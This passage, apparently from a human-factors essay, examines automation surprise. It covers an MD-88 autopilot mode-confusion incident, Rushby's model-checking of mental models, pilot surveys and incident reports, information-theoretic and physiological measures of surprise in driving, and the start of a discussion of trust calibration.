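The MD-88's autopilot has several modes for controlling a climb. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Neither mode stops the climb by itself, so the pilot has to arm a limit to make the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode and then holds the altitude.

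The crew had abandoned a landing and were flying level at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000, which armed the limit, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet the captain switched to airspeed mode, and the limit stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off, which also disarmed the limit. The limit was unnecessary as long as the autopilot stayed in the levelling-off mode.

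A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and back into vertical speed mode, with no limit armed. A few seconds earlier, the same action would only have made the aircraft climb faster towards 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pushed the button to hold the altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In a real flight, it could have entered airspace that a controller had assigned to another aircraft.

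All the conditions for a surprise were present. The autopilot changed mode without a command, and the captain apparently did not know or did not recall that levelling off disarms the limit. The only lasting sign of the change was a small window on the instrument panel that had gone from "ALT" to blank. Another window had shown the levelling-off mode for only a tenth of a second, too short for anyone to read it and hold back a hand already on the wheel. A captain who knew the rule could still have avoided the problem by leaving the wheel alone near the target altitude.

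The captain's explanation was also wrong. The limit had armed, but the autopilot later disarmed it. The captain noticed that the aircraft had not done what it should and corrected it within seconds, without tracing the cause. A pilot who believes that the limit sometimes fails to arm will probably check it more carefully at the start of the next climb, but that would not prevent a recurrence.

### A search for mismatches

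John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wanted to find such problems before pilots encountered them. His method describes both the automation and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. A program then searches the possible sequences of events for one after which the two state machines do not match.

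Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its current mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude) and whether the altitude limit is armed. The pilot's mental model has only one, which is whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this model, the limit stays in force from when the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches that altitude, unless the pilot cancels it. The model ignores the levelling-off mode, which is not necessarily a fault, since a good mental model leaves out details the user doesn't need.

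The two machines agree as long as the following holds:

pilot expects the aircraft to stop = (limit armed) or (autopilot in levelling-off mode)

The program, a tool called Murφ, found a violation in 0.24 seconds. It took three events:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Limit armed? | Pilot expects it to stop? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
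| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a description of the autopilot by hand and proposed a repair in which the limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it. When Rushby added the repair to his model and ran the search again, it found a new mismatch. If the pilot set the autopilot to hold its present altitude during the climb, the repaired autopilot would disarm the limit while the pilot still counted on it. Rushby corrected that, and the search found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the button again to cancel the limit while the aircraft was levelling off, the limit would disarm but the aircraft would continue levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button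 at that stage, and the search found no more mismatches.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects. The search made such effects easy to find, because each run took a fraction of a second and covered every sequence the model allowed. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a few of those sequences.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any time. This produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's beliefs were now correct after every action the pilot took. The result supports Andre and Degani's advice that displays should show the current state.

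The method requires a description of the automation with a manageable number of states, a plausible mental model, and a rule for when the two agree. Rushby kept the description small by leaving out speeds, climb rates and exact altitudes. He suggested taking the mental model from training materials or specialists, since researchers cannot observe a pilot's mental model directly. The same search could compare an instruction manual with the machine it describes, or check what a pilot trained on one aircraft would get wrong on another.

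If the method's description of the automation is inaccurate, the search may report false mismatches and miss real ones. Rushby said he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot. Even if the search finds no mismatches, it has checked only the mental model that the researcher supplied, so a pilot with a different misunderstanding could still be surprised. Rushby acknowledged that his approach leaves out overloaded attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model.

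His model doesn't represent how much time passes between events either. It treats a mode change a tenth of a second before the pilot acts the same as one ten minutes before, although a pilot could notice only the earlier one. It also can't show how often a sequence of events will occur. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined this kind of search with simulation to draw on the advantages of each.

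### Wrong without being surprised

Rushby's search finds mismatches, but a mismatch surprises the user only if they notice it. Suppose a controller had cleared the MD-88 to climb to 8,000 feet just before it reached 5,000. The captain would have entered the new altitude, which would have armed the limit again, and the aircraft would have levelled off at 8,000 feet as expected. The captain would still have misunderstood the autopilot but would never have found out.

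This matters for the second premise of the argument from tracing to oversight, that a user who can predict a machine meets with fewer surprises. The number of surprises depends on two things:

surprises = mismatches × share of mismatches the user notices

Suppose one pilot wrongly predicts what the automation will do 30 times a year and notices three of these mistakes. Another pilot makes only three such mistakes a year and notices them all. Both report three surprises a year, although the second predicts the automation much better. If a better display helps the first pilot notice half of the mistakes, that pilot's surprises will rise from three to 15. An airline that counted surprises might conclude that the display had made things worse, although the pilot had become safer.

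If monitoring stays the same, users who predict the machine better are surprised less often, because there are fewer mismatches for them to notice. But an airline cannot tell from a low number of surprises alone whether users predict the machine well or monitor it poorly.

The share that users notice is difficult to measure. One approach is to track pilots' eyes to see whether they look at the mode display. But Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without taking it in or understanding it. People can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

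### Three surprises a year

Most of what researchers know about surprises in ordinary flights comes from asking pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so the rate is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

Few of the surprises had serious consequences. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state (a condition the crew would want to avoid), and only one case involved damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. These numbers are small for one pilot, but a thousand such pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, of which perhaps 300 would lead to an undesired state. Woods and Sarter describe the same pattern, in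 which breakdowns that usually have no serious consequences occasionally contribute to an accident when other things go wrong at the same time.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. Experienced pilots may predict the automation better, which would fit the premise, but they may instead notice fewer mismatches or no longer think of familiar quirks as surprises.

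### Surprises in incident reports

Incident reports give a different picture because pilots usually write them after something has gone wrong. Trippe and Mauro searched the reports that US airline crews sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System about events in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions, and only 13% came during cruise.

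In the 213 cases where Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger, pilots' actions caused 66% of the surprises and technical systems caused 24%. Most of the pilots' actions were responses to outside prompts. In 52%, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another 20% they were dealing with equipment problems. Only 28% were unprompted. In many of the reports, the automation did exactly what the pilots had programmed, which was not what they thought they had programmed. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend displays that show where the aircraft will go, better training, and fewer late changes from controllers.

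A much larger but less specific study, *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (Sharma and Ganuthula, July 2026), searched 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022 for words such as "surprised", "startled" and "panic", and found them in 6.8%. Fatigue was a factor in 4.2% of the reports with these words and 2.3% of the others, which agrees with the Dutch finding about long duty periods. Loss of control of the aircraft was also more common in them (7.1% against 3.0%), but this does not show that surprise caused it, since losing control is itself startling.

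Problems with the human-machine interface, the factor closest to automation surprise, had the weakest association of the ten human factors the study reports. They appeared in 10.5% of the reports with these words and 9.2% of the others, a difference that is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The choice of search words may explain this. A search that includes "adrenaline" and "frightened" will find many bird strikes and sudden jolts, but it would miss a report that said only that the autopilot "did not capture the altitude".

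### Complacent pilots or complex systems

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave one of the two main accounts of why pilots fail to see surprises coming. They argued that when automation works well for a long time, people trust it too much. They become complacent, pay less attention to it, and lose track of what is happening. On this account, the remedy is to make users more resistant to complacency.

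The other account is about sensemaking, the process by which people fit what they observe into their current understanding of a situation. On this view, a pilot overlooks signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and then must find a new interpretation. The surprise comes mainly from not knowing enough about how a complex system behaves in that situation. The remedy is to simplify the system or to prepare crews for ambiguous and conflicting information.

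De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare the two accounts and concluded that it supports sensemaking. Their evidence is not very convincing on any of the three points they cite: whether pilots lost trust, who noticed the surprise, and what caused it.

Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said that their trust in the system had not changed, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. De Boer and Dekker see this as evidence against the complacency account, in which even a single failure may reduce trust considerably. But a claim that trust may fall is consistent with many pilots' trust staying the same, and 41% did report some loss. Someone worried about complacency might also find the unchanged trust troubling. How much the pilots should have trusted the system depends on whether the system or the pilot was at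 fault, which the survey could not check.

The survey also asked who had discovered the surprise. Of the 176 pilots who answered, 89% said they had noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alert and 5% the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker argue that if the complacency account were right, alerts and colleagues would have revealed more of the surprises. But the survey had asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" People who say this have usually just noticed something, so the question favoured surprises that pilots discovered on their own. The answers could not include mismatches that nobody noticed, where complacency would do the most harm.

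The share of surprises that controllers appear to notice first depends heavily on how the cases were collected. No Dutch pilot said that air traffic control had discovered the surprise. In Trippe and Mauro's sample of American reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of all cases. When the aircraft went off course, controllers noticed before the pilots in 63% of cases. This sample is probably biased in the other direction, toward problems that controllers noticed, because a pilot whom a controller has caught off course has a good reason to file a report. The true share of surprises that pilots notice first is therefore uncertain.

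The evidence about causes depends heavily on interpretation. Pilots could choose more than one cause, and for 63% of the surprises they chose "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker argue that a pilot who reports a malfunction has more likely misunderstood a system that was working properly, because certified aircraft systems rarely break or behave in ways their designers didn't intend.

This is probably right for some cases. The MD-88 captain blamed the limit for not arming when it had armed. But malfunctions can be rare and still cause a large share of surprises, because surprises are rare too. If automation malfunctions occurred on one flight in 300 and always surprised the pilot, they would account for about a third of all surprises at the Dutch rate. Technical systems set off 24% of the surprises in the American reports, although Trippe and Mauro could seldom verify that a component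 had failed. Only 19% chose the questionnaire's separate option for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems.

Without the reinterpreted malfunctions, the survey gives little reason to prefer either account. Pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency 38 times, which De Boer and Dekker give as 12%. That is 12% of the 315 causes pilots named, whereas the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 surprises. Too much trust was mentioned in 21% of surprises when counted the same way. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed the two about equally often. When asked about automation surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge only slightly higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 6.

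De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that their data depend on memory and on volunteers. They suggest, for example, that pilots might prefer to remember noticing the problem themselves, but they consider this explanation slightly far-fetched. They also object on principle to words like "complacency", which they think blame the operator without explaining anything.

The survey's better evidence for the sensemaking account is that surprises were more common in more complex flight modes, since this finding does not rely on pilots' own diagnoses. An explanation based on attention fits the higher rate during long duty periods at least as well. Both explanations could easily be true. The MD-88 captain may not have looked at the small window because he or she trusted the autopilot to level off. Or the captain may have seen no reason to look, believing that nothing had happened that could disarm the limit.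 Either way, the captain would have acted the same and noticed the problem at the same moment.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find mismatches without relying on pilots to notice them. They could pause a simulator just after the automation changes mode and ask pilots which mode it is in and what it will do next. Pilots who missed the change but know the rule when asked have a problem with attention, while those who saw the change and still expect the wrong thing have a gap in their mental model.

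## Measuring surprise

Pausing a simulator to ask pilots what the automation will do next would show whether their expectations are right, but not how confident they are. A nearly certain pilot and one who is half guessing can give the same wrong answer, but the aircraft's actual behavior should surprise the certain pilot more. Researchers have tried to measure surprise either by calculating it from probabilities or by recording how people react.

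### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal depends only on how probable the observer thought the event was:

surprisal = −log₂ P(event)

The result is in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed, measures how far the event changes the observer's beliefs. It compares the probability of each hypothesis after the event with its probability before:

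Bayesian surprise = sum over all hypotheses of P(after) × log₂ [P(after) / P(before)]

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones.

Suppose a driver is 95% sure that an automated car is in its normal mode, and gives a 5% chance to a hold mode in which it tends to stop and wait. The car then stops without visible cause. The driver thinks such a stop has a probability of 0.02 in normal mode and 0.80 in hold mode. The calculation goes as follows:

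1. Probability of the stop: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.059
2. Surprisal: −log₂ 0.059 ≈ 4.1 bits
3. New belief in hold mode: (0.05 × 0.80) / 0.059 ≈ 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for normal mode
4. Bayesian surprise: 0.68 × log₂(0.68 / 0.05) + 0.32 × log₂(0.32 / 0.95) ≈ 2.55 − 0.50 = 2.05 bits

The stop was about as improbable as four heads in a row, and it reversed the driver's main belief. Itti and Baldi also gave their measure a unit, the "wow", which *Novelty or Surprise?* defines as a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis. The driver's belief in hold mode rose nearly fourteenfold, or almost four wows.

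The flip of a coin that everyone knows to be fair has a surprisal of 1 bit, whichever side comes up. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because nobody learns anything about the coin from the result. The two measures also differ for a driver who is completely certain that the car is in normal mode. For this driver, the stop has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, more than for the driver with doubts. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because no evidence can change a belief held with complete certainty.

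Itti and Baldi would say that an event surprises people only if they learn from it, as *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* explains. This fits the coin better than it fits the stubborn driver, who would presumably be surprised by the stop but fail to draw the right conclusion. Some evidence from people does support their view. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* reports their finding that areas of a scene with high Shannon information, the quantity that surprisal measures, attract people's gaze, but that areas which change people's beliefs attract it most strongly.

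### Scoring surprise in traffic

The driver's probabilities in this example are invented. To calculate surprise on a real road, researchers need a source of expectations about what will happen next. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) took these expectations from a neural network trained to predict traffic. All three worked at Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis.

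The network takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. For each vehicle, it predicts several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread of likely positions along it that widens further into the future. Together these give a probability for every place the vehicle might be at a given moment.

Surprisal compares the vehicle's actual position with an earlier prediction, made one second before in this study. For Bayesian surprise, the researchers compared two of the network's predictions for a moment 0.2 seconds in the future, one made two seconds earlier and the other made just now. Comparing predictions can reveal a surprise sooner, because a car that has just braked hard is still close to its predicted position, but the prediction of where it will be next has already changed.

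Surprisal caused two practical problems. It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, although an earlier experiment by Macedo and colleagues had found that the most expected outcome does not surprise people. It also requires someone to divide the road into small cells, since a continuous position has no probability of its own. Halving the size of the cells roughly halves each probability and so adds a bit of surprisal, although nothing on the road has changed. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore proposed a measure they call Residual Information:

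Residual Information = log₂ [P(most likely outcome) / P(what happened)]

This is zero when the most likely outcome occurs, and the size of the cells cancels out.

Bayesian surprise has a different weakness, since people can learn something without being surprised. Suppose a car on a highway has had its turn signal on for a while. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal. Observers will change their beliefs when they find out which is true, but neither answer is unexpected. The researchers' other new measure, Antithesis, uses the same sum as Bayesian surprise but includes only outcomes that were less likely than average beforehand and have since become more likely.

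Applying the four formulas to the driver's beliefs about the car and to two coins shows how the formulas differ. One coin is biased, and everyone knows it will land on its rare side with probability 0.059, which is also the probability of the stop.

| Event | Surprisal | Residual Information | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops without visible cause | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
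| The car drives on normally | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A fair coin lands heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The biased coin lands on its rare side | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Some measures ignore events that are unlikely but uninformative, such as the biased coin landing on its rare side, which doesn't change the forecast for the next flip. This makes sense for drivers, who have to act on things that change the forecast, such as a car ahead starting to brake. A measure of how startled or puzzled people feel might need to include uninformative events too.

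Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried the measures on two events recorded by Waymo's vehicles. In one, a car suddenly cut into the lane to its left, in front of another vehicle. In the other, a car braked abruptly and stopped partway through a right turn, so the vehicle behind had to react. Surprisal stayed above zero even when nothing unusual was happening, and Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was. The peaks in Antithesis were lower when the researchers compared the present with a more recent prediction. They found no clear pattern in the effect of looking further ahead.

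The researchers demonstrated the measures on two events they picked because they looked surprising, so the demonstration can't show how often the measures would give false alarms. Nobody asked the drivers involved whether they were surprised. The researchers also left open how to filter out irrelevant events, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road, which might surprise a driver who saw it but would not affect their driving.

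### From surprise to braking

Researchers can time how long people take to react to a light in a laboratory, but on the road it is often unclear when to start timing. For example, a driver who slows down because the car ahead is approaching a red light isn't responding to that car's brake lights. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues point to an earlier proposal to start timing when the first surprising evidence appears, and to treat the driver's response as the result of such evidence building up.

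*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver built on this principle. Its preferences include keeping its speed, staying in its lane and, above all, avoiding collisions. Several times a second, it predicts how the situation might develop and scores its current plan against these preferences. The worse the plan scores, the faster "surprise" accumulates. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

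In one run, two cars were travelling 1.5 seconds apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, because at that distance the car ahead grows only slowly in the driver's field of view. Surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot between pedals took 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

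The researchers ran 896 such simulations with different speeds and gaps. Response times rose with the gap between the cars, much as they do in a meta-analysis of experiments with human drivers. At gaps of 1.5 seconds or less, response times stayed at about one second, perhaps because surprise takes some minimum time to accumulate.

For a harder test, *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator experiment from the University of Leeds. An oncoming car swerved towards the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most people escaped the steep and shallow swerves but collided in the medium ones, where it was hard to tell which way the other car would go. The paper's simulated driver collided in 82% of the medium cases. This fell to 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, so limited planning, as well as uncertainty, contributed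 to the crashes.

People in this experiment took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer, and the simulated driver's median times were close to theirs. But unlike the simulated driver, people steered sooner in shallow swerves than in steep ones. In shallow swerves, the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but suggest that people may differ in whether they prefer to brake or swerve.

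They had adjusted the simulated driver by hand to match human data from these two scenarios, so some agreement was expected. They then used the same settings for a third scenario, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection, and compared the results with those of a Canadian simulator experiment. They report that the model closely reproduced human behaviour there too. This is better evidence because they had not tuned the model on those data.

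A driver can be surprised quickly and still have a long response time. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern among drivers in head-on emergencies. A driver may see at once that an oncoming car is in the wrong place but wait to find out where it is going. The simulated driver did something similar. In one steep swerve, its first new plan changed little, and it found a way out only when it replanned about half a second later.

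Waymo (2026) now uses the model, under the name ReD (for Reference Driver), as a benchmark for how well its vehicles avoid crashes. The company says ReD can run on thousands of scenarios without people marking the surprising moments by hand. In the same announcement, Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft University of Technology, one of the model's developers, says it lets them simulate "the internal 'surprise' a driver feels". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the model was compared with what drivers did and when they did it.

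"Surprise" also has a narrower meaning here than in the formulas. An empty road at rush hour is improbable, but it would give the simulated driver no reason to change its plan, so little or no surprise would accumulate.

### Surprising or dangerous

An event can be surprising without being dangerous, and vice versa. In the master's thesis *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Chalmers University of Technology), Mao (2026) tested how far surprise and danger overlap in highway recordings. Mao labelled a sample of events as safety-critical or not, then used average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well different scores ranked the critical events above the rest.

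A simple measure, the time gap between the car that had cut in and the car behind it, scored highest at 0.982. Antithesis scored 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and Residual Information 0.781. The labels may have favoured the time gap. The thesis treats three seconds as the limit of criticality, and Mao describes one borderline event with a gap of 2.7 seconds that counted as critical although no crash was imminent.

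When Mao used the scores to search all the recordings for risky cut-ins, the surprise measures and the time gap identified the same 941 events. The time gap alone identified another 275, and the surprise measures alone identified only nine. In all nine, the gap stayed above three seconds, so the cars moved unexpectedly but left enough room.

Mao assumed that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction, which is a much cruder source of expectations than Waymo's network. Any lane change therefore counts as a surprise, even one that the driver behind saw coming. Mao set the alarm thresholds so that 5% of the moments in ordinary driving exceeded them. A car warning based on any one of these measures would therefore be on for about three minutes in every hour of normal driving.

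### Measures taken from people

Researchers can also measure surprise in people, most directly by asking them. Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overt Reactions*, put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car and gave them a word puzzle. Now and then the participants had to ask the car to play music or order food, or respond to an alert. Each task came four times in a row, and on the third the car made a mistake. It might play an artist with a similar name to the one requested, order the wrong food, or show an alert for an object that wasn't there. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how unexpected, confusing and frustrating the car's behaviour had been.

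The ratings clearly separated the car's mistakes from its normal behaviour, but were less good at separating kinds of mistake. The researchers had designed some mistakes to cause surprise, some confusion and some frustration, and expected people to rate all three kinds as highly unexpected. But people rated the "surprise" mistakes as less unexpected than the others. This may have been because a mistake involving a similar artist's name was easy to understand. Mistakes meant to confuse and mistakes meant to frustrate differed only in how frustrating people found them.

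Cameras recorded the participants' faces at the same time. On average, movements of the lips, brows and head differed between normal and unexpected behaviour, and blinking helped to tell surprise from confusion, but some people hardly reacted. Ngo and colleagues hope to build a detector that works in real time, but group averages don't show how often it would misjudge an individual.

Ratings depend on memory and on what people mean by the words. In *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*, Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014) reviewed the 134 startle reports from the US incident database. They found no sign of a sudden, intense stimulus in 85 of them and concluded that the pilots may have meant surprise. Memory matters more for events long past. In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2025) asked helicopter pilots to rate the stress and mental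 effort of such events from 0 to 100. These ratings measure how hard the event was to deal with, which may be quite different from how unexpected it was.

People's behaviour can show surprise without anyone having to ask them. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Gernot Horstmann in which people were performing a continuous action when something unexpected happened. The event interrupted 78% of them, for about a second on average. A detector that relied on interruptions would have missed the other 22% if they were also surprised, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were.

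Gaze offers more detail. In *Task-Irrelevant Expectation Violations in Sequential Manual Actions* (2016), people clicked on numbers in a practised order, and at some point one number appeared in a different font. The font made no difference to the task, but people often looked back at the number after clicking on it. People also tend to look at surprising features for longer. An eye tracker could detect this during operation, but a long look can have other causes, such as difficulty reading a display. It also doesn't prove that the person understood what they saw, as Mumaw and Billman warned.

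Pupils widen with arousal, so their size is an uncertain guide to surprise. In *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise*, Drążyk and Missal (2022) showed people a cue for where a target would appear. The target had one possible location in some trials and several in others. People's pupils were larger when there was only one, which the researchers think was probably due to greater arousal. They were studying anticipation of an uncertain event more than the reaction to it, but their result shows that pupils can be wide even when the target's location is completely predictable.

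Brain signals come closest to a working detector of surprise. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up an "error-related potential", a change in electrical activity that occurs when a person notices an error, including one made by a machine. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 studies that used this signal in work with robots, all of them in laboratories. In one line of work, a person made hand gestures and a robot had to learn which action each gesture meant. When the robot chose the wrong action, it used the person's brain signal to correct itself. The reported detection rates were 87.2% and 86.9%.

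A detector with a 13% error rate may be good enough for training a robot that is often wrong, but it would be much less useful for monitoring a reliable machine. If the machine does something unexpected in ten of every 1,000 actions, and the error rate is the same for expected and unexpected actions, the detector would catch about nine of the ten but also raise about 129 false alarms.

It is also unclear whether these signals show surprise or disapproval. In *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, people judged whether a gap in traffic was large enough for a turn, and a simulated self-driving car then acted against their judgement in half the trials. Participants who had noticed this would have had no firm expectation, so each of the car's decisions would have carried about 1 bit of surprisal, like a coin flip. They could still object to a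 turn through a gap they thought too small. The car never crashed, and participants became more willing to turn through small gaps themselves as the experiment went on, so what people find unacceptable can change during the experiment.

### Comparing the measures

No single measure does everything that a study of automation surprise would need.

| Measure | Whose expectation? | Counts mismatches the user misses? | Tells welcome from harmful surprises? | Works during operation? |
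|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, Residual Information, Bayesian surprise, Antithesis | The prediction model's | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accumulated surprise in a simulated driver | The simulated driver's | Yes, if the simulated driver would notice them | Responds mainly to harmful ones | Used so far in simulation |
| Ratings | The user's | No | Yes, if researchers ask | Only by interrupting |
| Response time | The user's | No | No | Only when the user has to act |
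| Gaze | The user's | Probably not | No | Yes, with an eye tracker |
| Pupil size | The user's, mixed with arousal | Unclear | No | Yes, in steady light |
| Brain signals | The user's | Unclear | Perhaps | In laboratories so far |

Like pilot surveys, most measures taken from people detect only the surprises that people noticed. Calculated scores avoid this problem, as does Rushby's search for mode mismatches, but they replace the user with a model. Using both kinds of measure would be more informative than using either alone. If a score based on the user's expectations is high but the user doesn't react, the user may have missed something. If the user reacts but the score is low, the model of the user's expectations may be wrong.

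Welcome and unwelcome surprises can both show that a user has misunderstood a system. A driver whose car unexpectedly finds a faster route has misunderstood the car just as much as one whose car unexpectedly stops. Whether a surprise is welcome matters more for judging harm. But a company that tried to minimise every surprise might remove the pleasant ones too.

### Whose surprise is it?

A calculated score describes how improbable an event was according to a statistical model, but an event that is likely under the model may still surprise the user. This is a serious objection, because Waymo's network learned from large amounts of traffic and receives data from sensors that cover every direction. A passenger may be reading, and even an attentive driver looks only one way at a time. The choice of model also matters. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025)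 found that with some kinds of prediction model, a surprise score more closely tracked how much road users were affecting one another.

The problem is worse when the surprising machine is the user's own. The traffic studies score the behaviour of other vehicles, which neither the user nor the prediction model can predict with certainty. A car's own computer, however, has data on which mode the car is in. Given that the car is in hold mode, the unexplained stop has a probability of 0.80 and a surprisal of only 0.3 bits, compared with 4.1 bits for the driver. If engineers calculated surprise from the car's own data, the score would be low when the driver was most surprised.

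One way to measure surprise is to model the user's expectations separately. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) did this for a traffic forecasting service, using one model to forecast traffic and another to represent what a typical user would expect. The service flagged situations that were unlikely under the user model, even if the forecasting model had predicted them, and could warn people about future surprises while the roads still looked normal.

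Another answer is that some uses don't require the score to match any particular person. Waymo wants to hold its vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, so it doesn't need to know how a driver who was looking at a phone would respond. But someone still has to show that careful drivers have the expectations that the model assumes.

None of the tests so far quite does this. Macedo and colleagues gave people the probabilities along with the outcome and asked how surprised they were, which tests a formula but not where the expectations come from. Schumann and colleagues compared their simulated driver's response times with people's. If the times match, the expectations may be right, but it may also be that errors in the expectations, the threshold and the pedal delay cancelled out. Mao's labels were about danger rather than surprise.

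A better test would measure expectations and surprise separately. Researchers could pause a simulated drive at preselected moments, some ordinary and some just before an unusual event, and ask participants how likely they think various next moves are. These answers would show whether the model's probabilities resemble people's. Other participants would see the same drives without pauses or prompts to think about what might come next, then rate their surprise afterwards. Their ratings would show whether a higher score goes with more surprise. The score should also predict the ratings better than a simple measure such as the distance to the nearest car, and should do so for new people and new situations.

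The test would be useful for automation surprises only if it included the user's own machine and its modes, and if researchers repeated it as users gained experience. In the worked example, the driver's belief in hold mode rises from 0.05 to 0.68 after one unexplained stop. A second stop of the same kind then has a surprisal of only 0.9 bits, compared with 4.1 bits if it were calculated from the driver's original beliefs.

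## What predictability and surprise do to trust

A driver whose car has twice stopped for no visible reason will be less surprised the third time, but has no more reason to trust the car. Yet the third premise of the argument from tracing to oversight is that fewer surprises justify more trust in a machine. To judge this premise, we first need to separate trust from two things people often confuse with it.

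### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on the subject uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, how well it serves the user's goals in a given situation.

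A pilot may trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to program it. An operator may have little trust in a controller but use it anyway because they lack confidence in their own skill. People can also rely on a machine more or less than its abilities justify. Researchers call relying on it too much misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They call relying on it too little disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

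Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the machine's performance in the current situation. Suppose a camera system recognises 90% of obstacles in dry weather and 50% in rain, and it rains a quarter of the time. It then recognises 80% on average. A driver who always expects it to recognise 80% is right on average, but trusts it too little in dry weather and far too much in rain. In Lee and See's terms, this driver's trust lacks specificity.

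Rail signallers seem to do better than this driver. In *Understanding Is Key*, signallers who used a system that sets train routes all agreed that it worked well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral. A single average would have hidden the most useful thing they knew about the system, which was when to take over.

Researchers often measure trust in ways that miss such differences. Many studies ask for one overall rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. Others count how often users follow a machine's advice. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), these studies use this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. But a user may follow advice because they already agreed with it.

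### Two accounts of what trust rests on

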